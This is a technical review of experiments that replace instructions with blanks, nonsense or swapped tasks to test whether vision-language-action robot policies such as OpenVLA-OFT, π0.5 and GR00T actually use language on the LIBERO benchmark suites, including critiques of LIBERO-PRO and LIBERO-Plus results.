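# Blank, nonsense and swapped instruction tests of vision-language-action robot policies

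## How robot policies take instructions, and how the tests change them

A vision-language-action (VLA) policy is a neural network that turns camera images, a written instruction and usually the robot's joint or gripper state into robot movements. Given the instruction "put the bowl on the plate", for example, the network sends the arm a series of small motion commands until the bowl is on the plate or time runs out. Engineers usually make such a policy by taking a model that can already answer questions about pictures and training it further on recordings of robots doing tasks.

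The instruction is supposed to decide what the robot does. Since 2025, several research groups have tested this by keeping the scene the same and replacing the instruction with an empty string, random letters or the instruction for another task. Some policies still carry out the task they learned in that scene. In *LIBERO-PRO*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) entered "xxx" and the arm still picked up the salad dressing. Yet in other scenes, policies of the same kind follow a swapped instruction almost every time. Explaining this difference requires some detail about how the policies learn, what the benchmark scenes look like and what each test can measure.

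### Learning from demonstrations

OpenVLA, an open-source model with 7 billion parameters, has a typical design. *OpenVLA* (2024) describes a visual encoder that cuts the camera image into patches and turns each patch into a vector. A small network maps these vectors into the space where a language model, Llama 2, represents words, so that the language model can process the image and the instruction as one sequence. The model then outputs an action instead of text. An action is seven numbers, three for moving the gripper, three for turning it, and one for opening or closing it. The developers split the range of each number into 256 bins and reassigned the 256 least used entries in the language model's vocabulary to stand for those bins.

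The training material consists of demonstrations. Typically a person steers a robot through a task by remote control while a computer records the images and the motion commands, and the whole recording carries one instruction. OpenVLA's developers used 970,000 recordings from real robots. The network learns from them by imitation, or "behavioural cloning": given the images and the instruction at some moment of a demonstration, it has to reproduce the action recorded at that moment. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *LIBERO*, the paper behind the benchmark that most of these tests use, write the objective for $K$ tasks as

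$$\min_{\pi}\ \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\ \mathbb{E}_{(o_t,a_t)\sim D^k}\Big[\sum_{t}\mathcal{L}\big(\pi(o_{\le t};T^k),\,a_t\big)\Big]$$

Here $D^k$ is the set of demonstrations for task $k$, $o_{\le t}$ is everything the robot has sensed up to step $t$, $T^k$ specifies the task (for a VLA policy, through the instruction), $a_t$ is the recorded action, and $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far the policy's output is from $a_t$. The error term does not measure whether the bowl reached the plate, or whether the network based its action on the sentence or the picture. If the picture is enough to predict the action, training does not directly push the network to use the sentence.

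A general model seldom works well at first on a new robot or in a new simulator, so engineers fine-tune it with a shorter round of the same training on demonstrations from the new setting. LIBERO supplies 50 demonstrations per task. Before fine-tuning on them, OpenVLA's developers deleted the steps in which the arm barely moved, because a model that had learned to imitate those steps froze during tests. They also replayed every demonstration in the simulator and discarded the failures, between 46 and 121 of the 500 in each group of ten tasks. Every instruction in the resulting data comes with a task to carry out, and Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026) point out in *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act* that this cleaning leaves no sample in which the policy should hold still.

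A checkpoint is one saved set of weights from a training run. Two checkpoints of the same model can behave differently, which matters when comparing studies. Zhou and colleagues tested OpenVLA with four checkpoints, each fine-tuned on a different part of LIBERO, but tested two other models with one checkpoint each. If a checkpoint was trained only on scenes with one task each, instructions were less useful during its training than if it was also trained on scenes shared by ten tasks.

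The original OpenVLA computes one action at a time, taking about a third of a second for each on a data-centre processor. Most newer policies predict a chunk, which is a short sequence of future actions. Kim, Finn and Liang (2025) rebuilt OpenVLA to do this in *Fine-Tuning Vision-Language-Action Models*. Their version, OpenVLA-OFT, predicts eight actions at once and carries out all eight before it processes a new image. With this and other changes, including a second camera on the robot's wrist, average success on LIBERO rose from 76.5% to 97.1%. The number of predicted actions a robot carries out before it processes a new image is called the execution horizon. During a long horizon the arm moves for a while without feedback, so the choice of horizon can affect how much a policy seems to be replaying a fixed path. Jang and colleagues set the horizon to eight for all six checkpoints they tested,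 although the public settings for those checkpoints range from 1 to 32.

Kim and colleagues also saw a real two-armed robot ignore instructions. They asked it to scoop one of three ingredients, or to put one of three items into a pot. Their full policy included FiLM, a component that uses the instruction to rescale the visual features. Without FiLM, the robot approached the named item 33% of the time, the rate expected from picking at random. They attribute this to spurious visual correlations that the policy learned in training.

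Several other models recur in the experiments. π0, from the company Physical Intelligence, joins a vision-language model to an "action expert". According to *π0* (2024), the action expert generates its chunks by flow matching, which starts from random noise and reshapes it step by step into a movement. Its successor, described in *π0.5* (2025), is meant to work in settings outside the training data. NVIDIA (2026) released GR00T N1.7, a model for humanoid robots, in April 2026 and gives its size as 3 billion parameters. Its line began with *GR00T N1* (2025), in which a vision-language model feeds a second network that also builds actions from noise. SmolVLA is a much smaller policy built around a 500-million-parameter vision-language model, and X-VLA is a single design meant for many different robot bodies. Fast-WAM is a world-action model, a robot policy that also learns to predict future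 video. Policies that start from noise can move differently on two runs with the same image and sentence, so careful tests fix the random seed.

### What the instruction adds in each LIBERO suite

LIBERO is a simulated tabletop benchmark with one robot arm. Liu and colleagues built it to study how a robot keeps learning new tasks without losing the ability to do old ones, not to test whether it follows instructions. They define a task by a distribution of initial states and a goal predicate. An initial state is the exact placement of the objects and robot at the start of an episode. The goal predicate, such as On(bowl, plate), is the simulator's yes-or-no check that the task is complete. The instruction describes the goal in words.

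Researchers usually report results on four suites of ten tasks each. In *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions*, Trinh, Azam and colleagues (2026) counted the scenes and goals in the task files of all four.

| Suite | Scenes | What varies across its ten tasks | A sample instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 1 | the goal | "turn on the stove" |
| Object | 10 | the target and the objects around it | "pick up the alphabet soup and place it in the basket" |
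| Spatial | 1 | the starting arrangement of the objects | in paraphrase: put the black bowl that stands between the plate and the ramekin on the plate |
| Long | 9 | scene, objects and goal | "turn on the stove and put the moka pot on it" |

In Goal, a bowl, a plate, a wine bottle and a box of cream cheese are on a kitchen table with a stove, a cabinet and a wine rack. The bowl can go on the stove, on the plate, on top of the cabinet or into its top drawer. The bottle can go on the cabinet or on the rack. The other tasks are to put the cream cheese in the bowl, push the plate to the front of the stove, open the middle drawer and turn on the stove. All ten tasks are possible from every starting position, so a policy can't tell from the scene alone which one the user wants.

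In Object, by contrast, the task is always to put an item in a basket, and each of the ten scenes has a different target item. Each target comes with its own set of surrounding objects, so the scene effectively identifies the target even without the instruction.

Spatial is harder to classify. Two identical black bowls stand on the table, and one of them has to go on the plate. Trinh and colleagues list "which of two identical bowls" as information that language must supply, while Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, call the instruction in this suite redundant by construction. Both descriptions are right, depending on whether the reader of the instruction has trained on the suite. Someone seeing the table for the first time would need the instruction to know which bowl to take. A policy that has trained on all ten arrangements, each with a single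 correct bowl, could learn to identify the bowl from the arrangement, so Xie and Alanwar's description is the one that matters for a fine-tuned policy. The same goes for Object.

Long has multi-step tasks, and eight of its nine scenes have only one task each. In the ninth, a living room, the robot must put either the soup and the tomato sauce or the cream cheese and the butter into a basket, depending on the task.

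Standard testing does little to break these associations. Zhou and colleagues observe that a LIBERO test episode keeps the instruction, visual setting, objects and success check of a training task, and shifts the starting positions only slightly. A policy can therefore score above 90% on Object without using its instruction. Liu and colleagues had earlier given some policies a numerical encoding of each task's description and others an encoding of a bare task number, and the policies given descriptions did no better. This suggests that a sentence could serve only as a label for telling tasks apart, though it does not show that those policies ignored their language input.

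### The interventions

All the tests discussed here change the instruction and leave the scene as it was. The policy starts from an initial state that the benchmark made for one particular task, called the designated task. The right-hand column gives what a policy that follows language should do.

| Replacement | Example | Expected behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Blank instruction | an empty string | stay still |
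| Nonsense instruction | "xxx" or "fdsgfdsgsd" | stay still |
| Generic request | "do something" | stay still |
| Unrelated sentence | "the sky is blue" | stay still |
| Swapped instruction | "turn on the stove", in an episode made for "put the bowl on the plate" | turn on the stove |

The expectation that the robot should stay still comes from Jang and colleagues, who argue that a robot should act only on a request or on an intent that it explicitly represents. This expectation is debatable for "do something", which a helpful person might take as permission to do anything. In every row but the last, the policy also faces an input unlike any in its training data, so whatever it does is extrapolation. A weaker expectation is easier to defend. If the instruction normally guides the policy, removing it should at least change what the robot does.

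Comparing different kinds of empty input helps show what a policy is reacting to. A blank removes all the words, "xxx" keeps some text without meaning, and an unrelated sentence adds grammar and ordinary vocabulary. If a policy stayed still for the blank but moved for "the sky is blue", its developers would know that it reacts to the presence of text and not to a request. Xie and Alanwar use a graded series: the original sentence, a paraphrase, a version with words missing, a version with only the content words, gibberish and an empty string.

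A policy may still receive text when the instruction is left blank. One public software package for running GR00T N1.7 silently replaces an empty instruction with "Perform the task.", and Jang and colleagues had to treat that as a separate condition. Other policies place the instruction inside a fixed template, so some text remains when the instruction is removed.

A swapped instruction needs a second task that the robot can do in the same scene. In Goal, every episode has nine alternatives. In Object, the tester can name another object on the table. Long has a ready-made alternative only in the living room scene with two tasks. Jang and colleagues use Goal, taking 20 initial states from each of the ten tasks. They run every instruction from the same 200 starting points with the same random seeds, so they can compare episodes that differ only in the instruction.

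### Three ways to score an episode

Suppose the initial state belongs to "put the bowl on the plate" and the tester types "turn on the stove". The benchmark's normal score, designated-task success, counts only putting the bowl on the plate. Completion of the instructed task counts only turning on the stove. Any-task completion counts any of the scene's ten tasks, including these two and others such as putting a bottle on the rack. To measure any-task completion, the simulator has to check the goal predicates of all ten tasks during the episode, whereas the standard test checks only one. Xie and Alanwar do this, as do Jang and colleagues, who check all ten after every step for up to 300 steps.

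The choice of score can reverse the apparent result. Suppose a policy always puts the bowl on the plate when given a blank instruction in Goal. That is its default task, the task a given checkpoint tends to carry out when the instruction contains nothing usable. Over equal numbers of episodes from all ten tasks, its designated-task success would be only 10%, because the bowl on the plate is the designated task in one episode out of ten, but its any-task completion would be 100%. A low designated-task score under a blank instruction could therefore come from a robot that sits still, one that fumbles, or one that competently completes a different task.

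In Object, by contrast, the default behavior in each scene is likely to be the designated task, so a policy acting on habit gets full marks.

### Why a blank and a swap are different evidence

If a policy completes the designated task under a blank instruction, it did not need the instruction for that task in that scene. It might still follow an instruction that named something else, because a network could use language when given an instruction and rely on the scene only when there is none. To rule that out, the tester has to give an instruction that conflicts with what the scene suggests.

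A swapped instruction conflicts with the scene by requesting a task other than the designated one. If the robot still completes the designated task, it has followed the scene despite a usable instruction, which is much stronger evidence against language control than success with a blank instruction. Failing the new task is weaker evidence. A robot that knocks over the milk and completes nothing may have been following the instruction but lacked the skill, so one needs to know what it did instead of the new task.

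Novelty complicates the comparison between suites. In Goal, Jang and colleagues find no significant difference between the ten tasks in where the objects start, so swapping the instruction gives the policy a pairing of sentence and scene that was effectively in its training data. In Object, a checkpoint has never seen the ketchup instruction in the scene made for soup. Two differences could therefore explain why policies obey swaps in Goal and disobey them in Object: whether the scene gives the task away, and whether the pairing is new. Success on a Goal swap shows that the instruction selects among familiar tasks, but it is little evidence of whether the policy could follow a new sentence, or a familiar one in a new scene.

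Earlier researchers on visual question answering and on navigation from written directions hid the picture or the text to find out whether a benchmark needed it. Xie and Alanwar note in their review that vision-language models often answer without using the image. *When Vision Overrides Language* (2026) applies the same idea to robots during training. It fine-tunes versions of X-VLA with the language input removed, and a version of OpenVLA-OFT only on blank instructions. A high score for one of these vision-only policies shows that the benchmark does not require language. To find out whether an ordinary policy, trained with the instructions, has come to rely on them, the tester has to change the instructions at test time.

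### Memorized movement, scene goal or instructed goal

Researchers' interpretations of the results fall into three hypotheses. The first is a memorized trajectory, meaning that the policy reproduces a movement path from training wherever the objects are now. Zhou and colleagues lean towards this hypothesis and write of "rote memorization of action sequences". The second is a goal fixed by the scene. In the salad dressing scene, for example, the policy would always go for the salad dressing because that has always been the task there, but it would find the bottle by looking and adjust if someone had moved it. The third is an instruction-set goal, meaning that the policy pursues an outcome because the current instruction names it.

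In an Object scene, a policy that replays a memorized path and a policy with a scene-fixed goal would both send the arm to the usual bottle, whether the instruction is nonsense or swapped. Changing only the words can't distinguish the two there, so the tester has to move or remove the bottle. A replayed path would still end where the bottle used to stand, while a policy with a scene-fixed goal would reach for the bottle's new position, at least within the range of positions it can handle.

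A policy can also fit more than one hypothesis. One that obeys swapped instructions in the Goal suite might have memorized ten paths and use the sentence to choose among them. Because objects there start in nearly the same places every time, following memorized paths would succeed about as often as pursuing the actual goals, and the standard score would not distinguish the two. Which hypotheses hold may also vary between checkpoints, or for the same checkpoint between a scene with one task and a scene with ten.

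## Nonsense instructions in LIBERO-PRO

Zhou and colleagues built LIBERO-PRO because they thought that high scores on LIBERO's familiar tasks revealed little about what a policy had learned. To state what a harder test should change, they define a task as

$$\mathcal{T}=(l,\,e,\,G),\qquad e=(\mathcal{W},\,\mathcal{O},\,R_0)$$

Here $l$ is the instruction, $e$ is the environment and $G$ is the goal predicate, which Zhou and colleagues call the success predicate. The environment consists of the visual setting $\mathcal{W}$, the objects $\mathcal{O}$ and their starting arrangement $R_0$. A policy's score is the probability that the robot satisfies $G$ before time runs out. LIBERO's own tests change only $R_0$, by amounts that LIBERO-PRO calls "visually imperceptible".

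LIBERO-PRO makes five kinds of change:

- Object: the colour, texture or size of the objects.
- Position: where the objects start.
- Semantic: the wording of the instruction, with the same meaning.
- Task: the target object or the action, and with it the success predicate.
- Environment: the background, lighting or work surface.

Zhou and colleagues tested OpenVLA, π0 and π0.5 with 50 episodes per task, or 500 for each suite and kind of change. Their "OpenVLA" is probably OpenVLA-OFT. In the code repository, they tell users to put the benchmark in a folder called "openvla-oft-main". The model's average of 97% on unchanged tasks also matches OpenVLA-OFT's published score and is far above the original OpenVLA's.

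### The salad dressing test

The nonsense test is a separate demonstration on one task from the Object suite. Zhou and colleagues replaced "Pick up the salad dressing and place it in the basket" with "fdsgfdsgsd" or "xxx". The arm followed nearly the same path as before, grasped the salad dressing and placed it in the basket.

This evidence is qualitative. Zhou and colleagues show pictures of the robot and refer only to "the model", without saying which of the three it was. They don't give the number of runs or measure how closely the paths matched. The code repository has a switch for each of the five standard changes but none for nonsense strings, and neither the repository nor the LIBERO-PRO project page gives a success rate for nonsense strings. The demonstration shows that a policy can complete this task without a usable instruction, but not how often this happens, though later studies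 measured such rates.

Zhou and colleagues infer that the instruction "contributes little to the decision-making process". This is reasonable for this scene, where salad dressing was the only target during training, but as a general claim about the policies it conflicts with their scores on Goal. OpenVLA scored 98%, π0 92% and π0.5 97%, while a policy that always carried out one default task would score only about 10%. All three must therefore have used the instruction to choose among the tasks.

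### Scores for paraphrases and changed tasks

The main results, in per cent, look like strong support for the view that policies disregard language:

| Policy | Test | Goal | Spatial | Long | Object |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | unchanged | 98 | 98 | 93 | 99 |
| | paraphrase | 98 | 97 | 96 | 98 |
| | changed task | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| π0 | unchanged | 92 | 97 | 82 | 98 |
| | paraphrase | 93 | 97 | 82 | 90 |
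| | changed task | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| π0.5 | unchanged | 97 | 98 | 93 | 98 |
| | paraphrase | 97 | 97 | 93 | 96 |
| | changed task | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Paraphrasing the instructions lowers success rates by at most eight percentage points, while changing the task lowers every policy's success rate to roughly zero. (The 0 for π0.5 on Goal should be 2, based on the ten task scores behind it.) Zhou and colleagues call the stability under paraphrase "illusory robustness", because new wording can't affect a policy that ignores wording altogether.

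However, *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* (Chen, Hou and colleagues, 2026) found a fault in the released code that undermines both sets of scores. LIBERO-PRO writes the paraphrase or new instruction inside the text file that defines each task, but its evaluation code takes the instruction from the file's name, which stays the same. The policy therefore received the original instruction in both tests, while the simulator checked the new goal. The maintainers have acknowledged the problem. In the LIBERO-PRO paper's formula for a changed task, the success predicate likewise becomes $G^{(T)}$ while the instruction remains $l$.

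With this fault, the paraphrase test simply repeats the standard test. On changed tasks, even a policy that followed instructions perfectly would score close to zero, because it would carry out the old task. *RageVLA* (2026) describes the same fault and could not determine which instructions were used for each entry on the LIBERO-PRO leaderboard. The original table may therefore provide very little evidence of how the three policies respond to language.

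Chen and colleagues corrected the code and ran 500 episodes for each score:

| Policy | Test | Goal | Spatial | Long | Object |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | unchanged | 96.4 | 98.4 | 91.8 | 98.6 |
| | paraphrase | 94.6 | 98.0 | 90.8 | 99.0 |
| | changed task | 21.2 | 53.0 | 17.0 | 11.0 |
| GR00T N1.7 | unchanged | 94.2 | 93.6 | 89.0 | 95.6 |
| | paraphrase | 93.8 | 88.8 | 88.4 | 97.6 |
| | changed task | 10.0 | 51.4 | 10.2 | 9.0 |

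Changed tasks are still much harder than unchanged ones, but π0.5 now completes about half of those in Spatial. *Continuous Reasoning for Vision-Language-Action* (Wu, Matsushima and Ota, 2026) reports a separate run, with 200 episodes per suite, in which π0.5 scored 17% on the changed tasks in Goal, 55% in Spatial, 17% in Long and 10% in Object. The paper doesn't discuss the fault, but its scores are close to the corrected ones, which suggests that its policy received the new instructions. OpenVLA-OFT still scored low in the same run, completing 2.5% of the changed tasks in Goal and none in the other suites.

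### Why a failed task is weak evidence

Even with the right instruction, a policy may fail a changed task because it lacks the skill. Zhou and colleagues build the changed tasks from familiar objects and actions, but can combine them in new ways. Suppose the instruction is to put the plate on top of the cabinet, when in training it was to put the bowl there. In the Goal demonstrations, the robot pushes the plate but never lifts it. A policy could interpret the new instruction correctly, move to the plate and then fail to grip it.

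The same problem affects a smaller test by Zhou and colleagues. A policy could put the bowl on the stove and turn on the stove when given each instruction separately, but it consistently failed when a single instruction combined the two in sequence. They conclude that the policy doesn't understand how the steps fit together. But the Goal demonstrations contain these steps only as separate tasks, so the policy was never trained to get from the end of one to the start of the other. That could explain the failure even if the policy understood the instruction.

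Chen and colleagues wrote a simple controller that reads the target's name from the instruction and gets the objects' exact positions from the simulator. It completed 90 of 100 changed Object episodes, so the arm can do these tasks and the instructions identify the targets correctly. Learned policies can also do many of the changed tasks. *Video Prediction Policy 2* (2026) reports that a newer model scored 58% on Spatial, 55% on Goal, 47% on Object and 31% on Long, with 100 episodes per suite. Its comparison table lists π0.5 at only 1% or 2%, but those figures come from earlier runs. Against π0.5's corrected score, the new model's lead on Spatial would be 5 points instead of 57.

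On Object, π0.5 scores 11% and the scripted controller scores 90%. This result is the hardest to attribute to a missing skill, because both the old and the new task consist of picking up an item and putting it in the basket. Some of the gap could still come from gripping a familiar item in an unfamiliar place.

To find out what the robot does instead of the requested task, Chen and colleagues made their own changes to tasks and scenes and had a person label videos of 381 π0.5 episodes. A second person labelled 117 of them and agreed in 91% of cases on whether the policy was repeating a trained behaviour. In the 120 Goal episodes, π0.5 did the original task, or something close to it, 55 times and a different trained task 44 times. It did what the altered task required, at least approximately, in 15 episodes and moved incoherently in 6. When several parts of a Goal task changed at once, it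 switched to another trained task in 21 of 30 episodes. Chen and colleagues point out that a policy that ignored language would mostly have stayed with the original task. The changed instruction did affect which task π0.5 chose, but the policy chose the wrong one.

Elsewhere π0.5 behaved much more as Zhou and colleagues describe. In the Long suite, where most scenes have only one trained task, it kept to the original task in 56 of 72 episodes and switched to another in 2. When the instruction in a Spatial scene named a new destination for the bowl, π0.5 followed the original placement in all 30 episodes. The bowl always goes on the plate in Spatial training, so training never required the policy to use the destination in the instruction.

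### Insensitive to nonsense, sensitive to paraphrase

Zhou and colleagues make two claims about wording that are hard to reconcile. They call the policy "largely insensitive to linguistic semantics" when describing the salad dressing test, but write in their introduction that policies show "severe sensitivity to even minimal instruction paraphrasing".

Both could be true of one policy, which might fall back on the scene when the text is gibberish but choose the wrong task when a paraphrase contains a word it associates with something else. There is little sign of such wrong choices in the scores, though. In the original table, the largest drop under paraphrase is from 98% to 90%, for π0 on Object, and the policies there may never have received the paraphrases. In the corrected runs by Chen and colleagues, π0.5 loses at most 1.8 points on any suite and GR00T N1.7 at most 4.8, so neither is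 severely sensitive to the paraphrases in LIBERO-PRO.

OpenVLA-OFT may be different. Wu and colleagues report that with paraphrased instructions it succeeds in 43.5% of episodes on Goal, 65% on Spatial, 38.5% on Long and 89% on Object, but they don't list its scores on unchanged tasks. Their copy did even worse when only the appearance of objects changed, succeeding in 8.5% of episodes on Goal and 5.5% on Long, where Zhou and colleagues had measured 96% and 81%. A poor checkpoint or a mismatch in the set-up could have lowered all of Wu and colleagues' scores, so it is unclear how much of the loss comes from the paraphrasing.

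A high paraphrase score can also mean different things in different suites. Wu and colleagues warn that paraphrase tests can be "spuriously forgiving", because a policy may repeat its usual movements while largely ignoring the words. That warning applies to Object, where π0.5 could in principle reach 99% without any instruction. But to complete 94.6% of the paraphrased Goal tasks, π0.5 had to work out from the new wording which of ten tasks the user wanted.

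### The claim of rote memorization

Zhou and colleagues conclude that LIBERO scores above 90% largely reflect "rote memorization". They argue that the scene triggers the memorized movement and the instruction has little influence. The salad dressing test supports part of this argument because it shows that, in at least one scene, the picture was enough for a policy to carry out the trained task.

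The bottle stood in its usual place, so the test gives no evidence that the movement itself was a replay. Zhou and colleagues also moved, replaced and removed objects, and those experiments test this more directly.

Nor can the scene be what selects the movement in every suite. Chen and colleagues propose a different kind of memorization for Goal, in which the instruction does the selecting. In their idealized model, a policy given the instruction $\ell$ picks the trained task

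$$k(\ell)=\arg\min_j\ d\big(f(\ell),f(\ell_j)\big)$$

where $\ell_1,\ell_2,\dots$ are the training instructions, $f$ turns an instruction into a vector and $d$ measures the distance between two vectors. The policy then performs the familiar movements for that task, whether or not they do what the user asked. This would explain why paraphrases work, since the nearest training instruction is usually the right one, and why an unfamiliar request in Goal often sets off another trained task.

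The nearest-instruction model explains the "xxx" result less well. The training instruction nearest to "xxx" would be the same in every scene, and there is no particular reason it would be the one about salad dressing. If the policy also carries out the usual task in the other Object scenes when given "xxx", it must be choosing the task from the image. One demonstration in one scene isn't enough to establish this.

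## Blank instructions and replaced targets in LIBERO-Plus

The salad dressing demonstration covers a single task. In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave a policy blank instructions in all four LIBERO suites, and in one suite they also asked for a different object than usual. They conclude that policies "tend to ignore language instructions completely". Their experiments support this well for the Object suite, but for the Goal suite it conflicts with how the suite works and with some of their own scores.

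The conference version, *LIBERO-Plus* (2026), no longer has this conclusion in its abstract. Its supplement still describes the policies as "visual pattern matchers".

### Seven changes to the test episodes

LIBERO-Plus is mainly a test of robustness. Fei and colleagues changed one aspect of an episode at a time and measured how far the success rate fell. Four of the ten policies they tested are OpenVLA-OFT or close relatives: the standard version, a version without the wrist camera, a version trained on all four suites together, and RIPT-VLA, which trains OpenVLA-OFT further by trial and error. The other six are OpenVLA, π0, its variant π0-FAST, NORA, WorldVLA and UniVLA.

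The table gives success in per cent for two of the policies, and the average loss over all ten in percentage points.

| Change | OpenVLA | OpenVLA-OFT | Average loss, ten policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 76.5 | 97.1 | |
| background textures | 25.3 | 92.4 | 23 |
| rewritten instruction | 26.8 | 81.5 | 25 |
| lighting | 4.4 | 85.8 | 30 |
| object layout | 31.6 | 77.1 | 30 |
| image noise | 19.3 | 76.7 | 40 |
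| robot's starting pose | 4.1 | 37.2 | 60 |
| camera viewpoint | 1.1 | 59.7 | 62 |

Rewriting the instruction causes the second-smallest average loss, 25.3 points. Fei and colleagues found this surprising and suspected that the policies rely on language less than their name implies. But the ranking is weak evidence for that, because the sizes of the changes aren't comparable. Some camera changes move the viewpoint up to 75 degrees around the scene, and it isn't obvious how much an instruction must change to match that.

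The loss is also sizable in absolute terms. OpenVLA lost almost 50 points, about two thirds of its successes. OpenVLA-OFT lost 15.6 points, more than it lost to new lighting or a new background, although Fei and colleagues describe it as "barely affected".

Some of these losses may come from how Fei and colleagues selected the episodes. According to the supplement to *LIBERO-Plus*, they generated 14,000 altered episodes and discarded those that all or most of their baseline policies could solve, which left 10,030. The remaining rewritten instructions are therefore harder than a typical rewrite, while the scores in the "none" row come from ordinary LIBERO episodes.

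### Three explanations for the small loss

A language model rewrote the instructions in three ways. For "push the plate to the front of the stove", one rewrite adds a distraction by starting with "before turning on the burner". Another replaces object names with descriptions, so the plate becomes "the flat surface used for holding food". A third changes how much reasoning the sentence requires, as in "make sure the plate ends up at the front of the stove".

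Fei and colleagues consider three reasons why such rewrites might do little harm:

- The policy understands language well enough to cope with new wording.
- It picks out a few keywords and matches them to a task.
- It makes little use of the instruction and works out the task from the image.

They consider keyword matching unlikely because the rewrites with descriptions remove the keywords, and success hardly fell. To decide between the other two, they ran the blank-instruction and replaced-target tests. This reasoning assumes that one explanation covers all four suites, but the scores by suite in the supplement suggest otherwise. These are the success rates with rewritten instructions, in per cent:

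| Policy | Goal | Spatial | Long | Object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 53.2 | 80.5 | 87.0 | 99.0 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, trained on all suites | 47.6 | 92.7 | 88.3 | 98.5 |
| RIPT-VLA | 45.4 | 99.7 | 88.3 | 80.8 |
| π0 | 39.3 | 58.8 | 68.4 | 70.0 |

OpenVLA-OFT succeeds almost every time on Object, where the scene shows the target, but only about half the time on Goal, where the policy needs the instruction to know which of ten tasks to do. Goal is also the worst suite for six of the other nine policies. A policy that ignored wording would not lose more on Goal than on Object when the wording changed. The policies may well be ignoring the instruction on Object, but they must be using it on Goal, where they often misinterpret the rewrites. Keyword matching is still a plausible explanation of how they use the instruction on Goal.

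One failure in the supplement also shows a rewritten instruction changing what the robot does. The rewrite called the target a dark-coloured dish, and the robot went for the cookies instead.

Fei and colleagues fine-tuned OpenVLA-OFT on over 20,000 additional demonstrations with altered scenes or rewritten instructions. Its success with rewritten instructions rose from 87.0% to 94.8% on Long but only from 53.2% to 55.1% on Goal. They don't explain the difference, but some of the Goal rewrites may be too obscure. The one about the plate calls the front of the stove "the area designated for cooking heat adjustment", which a person could easily take to mean the knobs.

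The choice of rewrites also affects how policies rank. *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (2026) tests six newer policies on both the LIBERO-Plus rewrites and LIBERO-Para, a separate set of paraphrases. Cosmos Policy comes second on the LIBERO-Plus rewrites with 89% and fifth on LIBERO-Para with 71%. The two rankings have a correlation of only 0.60.

Fei and colleagues interpret a similar result differently when it comes from a real robot. In a cookie-picking task, rewriting the instruction lowered success from 66.7% to 46.7%, the smallest drop among the six changes they tried. They attribute this to diverse training data, which they think gave the policy robust representations of language, though they reject a similar explanation for the simulation results. The scores come in steps of 20 points, which suggests about five attempts per condition, too few to tell which explanation is right.

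### Removing the instruction

Fei and colleagues replaced the instruction with an empty value and report that OpenVLA-OFT's success on Object stayed largely unchanged. A blank instruction is the same in all ten Object scenes, so OpenVLA-OFT must have used the image to choose among the ten targets.

This is unsurprising given the model's training. Each standard OpenVLA-OFT checkpoint is fine-tuned on a single suite, so the Object checkpoint was fine-tuned on only ten scenes, each with one instruction. Fei and colleagues write that the model "degenerates into a form that disregards language", which reasonably describes its behaviour on Object without an instruction.

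The results for the other suites are harder to accept. Fei and colleagues say that success degraded significantly only on Long, which implies that it held up on Goal. But the image doesn't reveal the designated task on Goal, so a policy with a single default task would score only about 10%, and varying its choice of task wouldn't help. Suppose the robot completes at most one task per episode, and completes task $i$ with the same probability $p_i$ whichever task is the designated one. Its average score over the ten tasks is then

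$$\frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10}p_i\ \le\ \frac{1}{10}$$

because the probabilities add up to at most 1. OpenVLA-OFT normally scores about 98% on Goal, so a blank instruction should cost it nearly 90 points.

Other policies' success rates do fall by that much. In *Success Rates Are Not Model Properties*, Ide, Nishizawa and colleagues (2026) gave eight policies an empty instruction in 500 Goal episodes each. The policies had succeeded in 78% to 98% of episodes with the proper instructions, but with the empty one, three never completed the designated task and the best, X-VLA, completed it in 9.2% of episodes. OpenVLA-OFT wasn't among the eight, but the same limit should apply to it.

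On Long, by contrast, a policy could score about 90% without any instruction. Eight of the ten tasks each have their own scene. The other two share a living room scene, where the policy could do the same task every time and succeed on about half the trials. Blanking the instruction should therefore lower the score greatly on Goal and could lower it only slightly on Long, which is the opposite of what Fei and colleagues report.

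A mix-up between Goal and Long would explain this, though that is only a conjecture. Suite labels do seem to have been swapped elsewhere in the project. The supplement lists 354 rewritten instructions for Spatial and 390 for Object, while Ide and colleagues counted 390 for Spatial and 354 for Object in the benchmark's task data. Another possibility is that the software kept sending the original instructions, as it did in LIBERO-PRO. That would explain the high score on Goal, but then success on Long should not have dropped.

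Fei and colleagues argue that the reported loss on Long occurs because long tasks depend more on the instruction and so force the model to attend to language. The suite gives little support for this explanation, since the scene alone identifies most of its tasks. The instruction also does not help the robot track its progress, because it is the same at every step. Trinh and colleagues tested a policy that writes out its reasoning before it moves. Corrupting that reasoning lowered its score on Long by only 4.7 points, though they did not test whether the loss was statistically significant.

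If success on Long did fall, the blank may have made the robot's movements slightly worse, because an empty string is an unfamiliar input and small errors add up over a longer task. If a blank reduced the chance of completing each of two stages to 80%, the robot would complete both only 64% of the time. Such a loss would show that the blank disturbed the policy, but not that the policy normally uses the instruction to choose a goal. Telling these explanations apart would require checking whether the robot went for the wrong objects or mishandled the right ones.

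### Asking for another object

A blank instruction doesn't conflict with the scene, so Fei and colleagues also replaced the target object in the instruction and goal predicate with another object in the same scene. For example, "pick up the alphabet soup" became "pick up the tomato sauce". The 2025 paper places this test in the "layout" suite, which LIBERO doesn't have, but the supplement identifies the suite as Object.

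Success fell nearly to zero, with an especially steep drop for OpenVLA-OFT. On its own, this could mean that the policies understood the request but couldn't pick up the new item from where it stood. The supplement, however, includes five recordings that show what the robot did instead:

| Requested object | Object the robot put in the basket |
|---|---|
| butter | alphabet soup |
| butter (second recording) | alphabet soup |
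| tomato sauce | butter |
| salad dressing | chocolate pudding |
| milk | cream cheese |

Each time, the robot competently completed the task it had learned in that scene, even though the new instruction was usable and its words were familiar. A lack of skill with the new item might explain a failed grasp, but it doesn't explain why the arm went to the old item and put it in the basket.

Five recordings are too few to show how often this happens. Fei and colleagues say that the robot kept to the original target in "nearly all" the cases they examined, but they don't say how many there were or which policy each recording shows. A later benchmark, *ManipScope* (2026), records which object the policy acts on, so one can tell a wrong choice of object from a failed grasp.

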